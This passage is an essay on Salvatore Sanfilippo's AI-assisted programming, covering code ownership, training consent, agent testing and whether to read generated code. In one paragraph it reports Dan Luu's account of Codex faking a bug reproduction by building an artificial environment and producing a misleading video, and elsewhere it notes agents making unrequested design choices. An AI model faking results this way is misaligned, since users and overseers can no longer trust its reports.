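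Several readers on Hacker News thought that he had drawn a sharp distinction where there is only a difference of degree. xixixao called it a false dichotomy and said that a programmer can work at every point between the two in a single project. Havoc pointed out that even a person who writes one prompt has an intention and tries out the result, so nobody is entirely outside the process.

Sanfilippo's involvement in the three projects ranged from no prompts, to one important correction, to four months of close attention. Later in the same post, he gave a milder definition of vibe coding as making software "without much understanding of what is going on". This definition is easier to defend because understanding comes in degrees. It also accounts for the cassette loader, where he understood the program well enough to know what to change.

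An outsider usually could not tell the two practices apart from the finished code. If two emulators both pass ZEXALL, for example, the code does not show whether a person chose to execute whole instructions or the model happened to do it that way. The documents around the code are better evidence, and Sanfilippo left the collected documentation in the Z80 repository, where anyone can inspect it. But a good process does not guarantee a good program, and a vague request sometimes gets a lucky result. In June 2026 he conceded on antirez that automatic programming does not match the best handwritten software in structure or economy, though he thought that in good hands it usually beats decent handwritten code. Users and reviewers therefore have to judge the software itself, and one reader similarly argued that branding cannot change the result if it is slop.

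### Whose code is it?

The same problem affects his claim to own the code. A reader named freestingo argued that if Sanfilippo can call Claude's code his own because he directed it, so can everyone else. Sanfilippo could answer that he directs more than most people do, but then ownership is a matter of degree as well. Another reader, norir, considered the code a collaboration and compared Sanfilippo to a composer who takes credit for an opera's words after giving the librettist a rough plot. The comparison suits a short prompt better than the Array, where Sanfilippo spent a month on the specification and rewrote parts of the code himself.

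A third reader, heavyset_go, said that the US Copyright Office does not protect AI output unless a person makes significant creative changes to it afterwards, however much effort went into the prompts. If so, the Array has a much better claim to protection than flux2.c, none of which Sanfilippo wrote. The rule could also affect the Z80 emulator, which he released under the MIT license. That license lets anyone reuse code as long as they keep the copyright notice, a condition that may be hard to enforce if nobody holds the copyright.

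"Mine" makes most sense as a promise to take responsibility. In dvrp's thread, a reader asked Sanfilippo whether he would be the first to accept blame when such code failed in production. "Absolutely yes," he replied. He wrote that developers were still accountable for their errors. Because they could use AI to do far more testing than before, he argued, anyone who added code without a rigorous process was at fault. This standard is useful because it applies equally to code that a person typed, directed or accepted without looking at it.

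He had less success with the objection about training data. In the January post he had called pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of existing text and code, "our collective gift". A reader called jakkos answered that many open-source programmers had explicitly refused to let anyone train models on their code, so for them it was not a gift. Jakkos had also seen models produce code recognizably from a particular book or blog post, without credit.

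Sanfilippo replied that all human culture builds on earlier work, and that programmers have always studied other people's code, absorbed it and reproduced it with changes. He added that the best-known open-source developers tend not to object to training, though he accepted that they cannot speak for everybody. He did not object himself, and had written on antirez earlier that month that he felt "great to be part of that", because he saw it as continuing his efforts to make code and knowledge available to everyone. But jakkos pointed out that models, unlike book authors, usually don't credit their sources.

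He made a fuller argument in another antirez post, about using AI to rewrite existing programs. He explained that copyright protects code as written, but not a program's ideas or behavior, and that programmers relied on this when they rewrote the Unix tools for GNU, the free-software project. He considered such rewrites fair, even with AI, but thought that a good citizen should add something new, such as lower memory use or fewer bugs. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of copying, but it does not address consent, since a company can train a model on code against the author's wishes even if the model never reproduces a line of it.

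## Does he still think programmers should read the code?

In June 2026, Sanfilippo conceded on antirez that automatic programming falls short of the best handwritten software, but he proposed using AI for testing to make up some of the difference. Automatic programming could finish in a few weeks a project that might otherwise take many months, he wrote, though with some loss of quality. In testing, he thought AI could do things people had mostly skipped, without any loss of quality. Five weeks later, he argued that most programmers should put their time into testing and design and largely stop reading the code.

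### An agent as tester

Most projects have an automated test suite, and before a release people may also try the program by hand. Sanfilippo pointed out that a suite can run every line of code and still miss many of the states a program can be in. For example, a program with ten independent on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, but two tests may be enough to run every line, one with all the settings on and one with them all off. Manual checks can find some of the remaining errors, but they take a lot of time.

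He lists these checks in a text file for a coding agent. Before a release, the agent reads every change since the last version, works out what the changes could break, and runs the checks with particular attention to those parts.

His example was DwarfStar, a program that runs large language models on hardware people can own, such as a high-end MacBook. He had built the first version in a week that spring and wrote on antirez that this would have been impossible without GPT-5.5. One of the checks is to run a model across two MacBooks, using all the model files on both machines, and make sure the output is coherent. Another is to make sure the new release is no slower than the last. The file includes instructions for the agent to log in to the machines, but no expected speed, since that changes with every optimization.

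He used a similar method for Redis Array. An agent built a large application on the new data type, set it up as a company would in production, simulated days of use by many people, and looked for anything odd. He also suggested asking agents to find features that users would consider surprising, sloppy or poorly documented.

Readers discussed the idea on Hacker News after Chrisszz (2026) posted a link to the essay, *A new era for software testing*. One asked why the agent shouldn't write automated tests instead, which anyone could rerun. Automated tests would work for the speed check, but not for deciding what to examine based on the latest changes. Another reader thought the method could supplement ordinary tests, as Sanfilippo had proposed. A third, kulahan, called it "the blind leading the blind" because models sometimes overlook errors in their own output. A fourth, marshalhq, had tried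 mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately breaks the code to see whether the tests fail. This revealed a test that still passed when the function returned only an empty string.

The engineer Dan Luu described a worse experience in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the test by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result. He kept using agents, and he has since seen a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce much better quality than any review-based workflow he knows of. He admits he may be biased, because he spent his first ten years at a company whose testing methods happen to suit LLMs.

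### The argument of 13 July

Sanfilippo gave three reasons for not reading the code in a July post on antirez, *Control the ideas, not the code*. First, there is too much of it. Anyone who generates 5,000 lines a day would have to read more than ten lines a minute for eight hours to keep up. Second, models write individual functions very well but are worse at large designs, so reading the functions one by one is a slow way to find the mistakes that matter. Third, reading takes time away from deciding where the software should go, thinking of new features and optimizations, and testing.

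He would rather describe the design he wants, ask the agent how a specific part works, and judge whether the answer is right. He would also have LLMs write a DESIGN.md file that explains each data structure in ordinary language, including its ideas and implementation tricks. Someone who wanted to change Redis's sorted sets, which keep items ordered by score, would read that file first and then know what to ask an agent for. He stressed that this was not vibe coding, because the programmer still controls the ideas.

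The first reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody has to generate 5,000 lines a day. Sanfilippo himself thinks models write too much code mostly because people instruct them badly. The third reason is sound, but its strength depends on how many problems reading the code would catch that testing would miss.

The second reason rests on an observation he had made before. In July 2025 he also complained that models made choices that were fine locally and poor overall, but he concluded then that programmers should follow every step. His new conclusion makes sense if a programmer can spot a bad design by asking about it. But when he read the Redis Array code line by line, he found design errors as well as small inefficiencies, even though he had written the specification himself and the tests passed. In July he said he had changed that code to keep it clean and readable, a milder account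 than he had given in May.

### What DwarfStar shows

Sanfilippo's main evidence was DwarfStar. He said he had added two models to it, DeepSeek v4 and GLM 5.2, "in a completely automated way". He compared the results with other programs that run the same kinds of models and found that the others sometimes contained more errors. Some were subtle mistakes that accumulated and damaged the model's output. Others slowed a program down once the context passed a certain length, because its code for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, did unnecessary computation. He did not name the programs or say how many errors he found.

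On 22 July he wrote on antirez that the "automated" work on these two models had still taken "a lot of steering", and that he had read up on how their attention worked. DwarfStar also draws heavily on code that people wrote and read. In the README of its *ds4* repository, he and his contributors credit llama.cpp, an older program largely written by hand. They used its code and tests as "an essential reference" and kept or adapted some of its parts. DwarfStar also supports only a few models, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than a general program.

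Still, its developers can check it without relying on anyone's opinion of the code. According to another version of DwarfStar's README, they test it against official logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. If the scores match, the program is probably running the model correctly, whoever wrote the code.

Luu gives a similar example in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*. While testing pgrust, an AI-assisted rewrite of the database Postgres, the programmer Michael Malis found several bugs in Postgres itself, including memory errors and an overflow in its money type. People had been reviewing the Postgres code for decades. Thorough testing can therefore find errors that many reviewers have missed, though this doesn't show that the reviewers found nothing of value.

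### The exception for Redis

The day before the July post, Sanfilippo made the same argument on X, and Matteo Collina asked him whether he checked all the AI-generated code for Redis. Collina chairs the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sanfilippo answered in the post that he did check it all but now thought this was mostly pointless. He kept doing it "out of respect for users", since Redis is widely used and many programmers will open its files and change them by hand.

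At the time he was working on a change that would halve the memory used by sorted sets. He expected Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find far more errors in it than he would, especially race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. He had not yet submitted the code when he made this prediction. Even if he is right, his own review could still be worth the time if he finds errors the models miss.

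Collina had explained his view in January in *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026). He lets AI write most of his fixes but reviews every change, and he wrote that "the moment I stop reviewing is the moment I stop being responsible". When he fixes a security hole, he wants to know whether the fix stops the attack, which passing tests may not show. He had also accepted code he did not fully understand, and found its bugs harder to fix later. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, takes the same position in *A human in control* (2026). He accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that review is just as useful however the code was written.

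Sanfilippo also takes responsibility for the code he ships, but he thinks he can do that by testing it. Each position may be reasonable for different kinds of software. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani points out that the right approach to review depends on who is coding, since someone working alone on a program nobody uses yet faces a different problem from a team maintaining old software. Sanfilippo's practice fits this, since he reads all the code for Redis, although he thinks reading it is pointless even there.

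### "We are Linus, now"

In a 25 July post on antirez, adapted from one of his YouTube videos, Sanfilippo compared the programmer's new role to that of Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. He argued that many people could have written the first version of Linux, but that Torvalds was unusual because he soon stopped writing most of the code and concentrated on leading the project. Torvalds sometimes studies one part closely, or rewrites it, but he usually doesn't read each patch line by line. He talks to the maintainers of each part and decides which features and designs to accept.

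"We are Linus, now," Sanfilippo wrote, with agents in place of the maintainers. He thought this was easier than Torvalds's job because agents answer faster and there are fewer people to deal with. But he thought it still takes talent and training, and he used the comparison to argue against people who say that LLMs make programming easy for everyone.

The comparison shows how someone can direct software without reading all of it, but Torvalds can skip most patches because other people have read them. Collina, who maintains several projects, says he spends most of his time reviewing code from contributors he has never met. If an agent does the maintainer's job and the programmer does Torvalds's, there may be no person who has read the code.

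Maintainers also have reputations to protect. Two months before Sanfilippo's comparison, Willison (2026) described the same problem in his own work in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*. He had always separated vibe coding from what he calls agentic engineering, in which a professional uses agents to build good software, with attention to security and maintenance. But as agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line, even in software he uses in production. If he asks Claude Code for a simple web service that runs a database query, he knows it will get it right.

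He justified this to himself by thinking of large companies, where a manager will use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code. But he remained uncomfortable, because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code "can't take accountability for what it's done". He also worried about the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong so far. A good record can mislead them, since an agent that gets one change in a hundred wrong still has about a 60% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

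Willison responded by giving more weight to whether someone has used the software. An agent can produce a project with a hundred commits, a beautiful README and thorough tests in half an hour, so these no longer show that anyone took care. He would rather have a program that someone has used every day for two weeks. This supports Sanfilippo's emphasis on trying software out, but an agent that simulates users is a weaker test than real use.

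### When the code and the description differ

Several programmers responded to the July post in *control the ideas not the code*, a discussion on the forum Tildes. One could not see how Sanfilippo could be sure that the code reflected his ideas if he never looked at it. Another warned that agents start making their own decisions when they run into an obstacle, and that newer models do this more because they are trained to keep going.

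In a good example from one reply, a programmer had asked Opus 4.8 for a short script to update a network route whenever a connection changed. Opus added code to work out the gateway's address if the system didn't supply it. The system omits the address only when there is no default route yet, so there is nothing to work out, and it runs the script again once the route appears. The script would have worked, and the extra code would probably have sounded sensible in a summary of the design.

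The Bloom filter that GPT-4 wrote for Sanfilippo in January 2024 had a more serious fault of this kind, because it used fewer hash functions than its own formula called for. Someone who asked only about the design might have heard about the formula and missed the mistake. Reading the code would have exposed it, but so would a test that counted false positives. Sanfilippo's method can therefore catch such errors, as long as someone thinks to test for them.

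A second agent can also compare the code with the plan. One programmer on Tildes has Claude write a plan, reviews the plan in a fresh session, and has another fresh session audit the finished code. The programmer used to read every line but now skims most changes for a few minutes and lets some small fixes through unread.

But a reviewer built on the same model as the author may overlook the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of bugs together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same bugs. Sanfilippo's use of models from two companies should help, although their training data probably overlap a great deal. Checking against an outside standard, such as the official logits, avoids the problem, but no such standard exists for a race condition in Redis.

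### Who will be able to judge?

Sanfilippo's one doubt about his July argument concerned young programmers, who may not have enough experience to form a mental model of how a program works. He did not know whether they would need to understand code in detail, but he thought they should learn to write programs by building a small interpreter, a small database or a hash table. He doubted that checking an LLM's output for a customer's website would teach them as much.

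This is sensible advice for beginners, but experienced programmers may also lose touch with code they never read. A commenter on Tildes argued that responsible engineering includes going slowly enough to keep a mental model, even if it means producing less. Ronacher (2026) made a related point about teams in *The Tower Keeps Rising*. Before agents, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's code had to read it and ask questions, so both found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. He wrote that much of that effort was waste, but some of it "synchronizes people". A DESIGN.md file could preserve part of this understanding, though Ronacher thinks it is rarely all written down in one place. Losing that understanding would matter less to Sanfilippo on DwarfStar, where he directs the ideas himself, than to a large team.

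He had not revised the argument on antirez by early December 2026, when the newest post there was from 28 July and dealt with the risks of AI. By late November, DwarfStar's README described people as "leading the ideas, testing, and debugging" and did not mention reading the code. It said there would be a big round of testing before each release, but still called the software "beta quality" and said new versions might break things.

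The code had also become a source of examples for agents. In his 22 July post, Sanfilippo reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had added a new model to DwarfStar in about two hours, partly because it could follow the examples already in the program. Agents can also follow bad examples. After about a dozen sessions, a programmer on Tildes found the same redundant block of code in six places, apparently because the agent had treated the first one as a pattern to copy.
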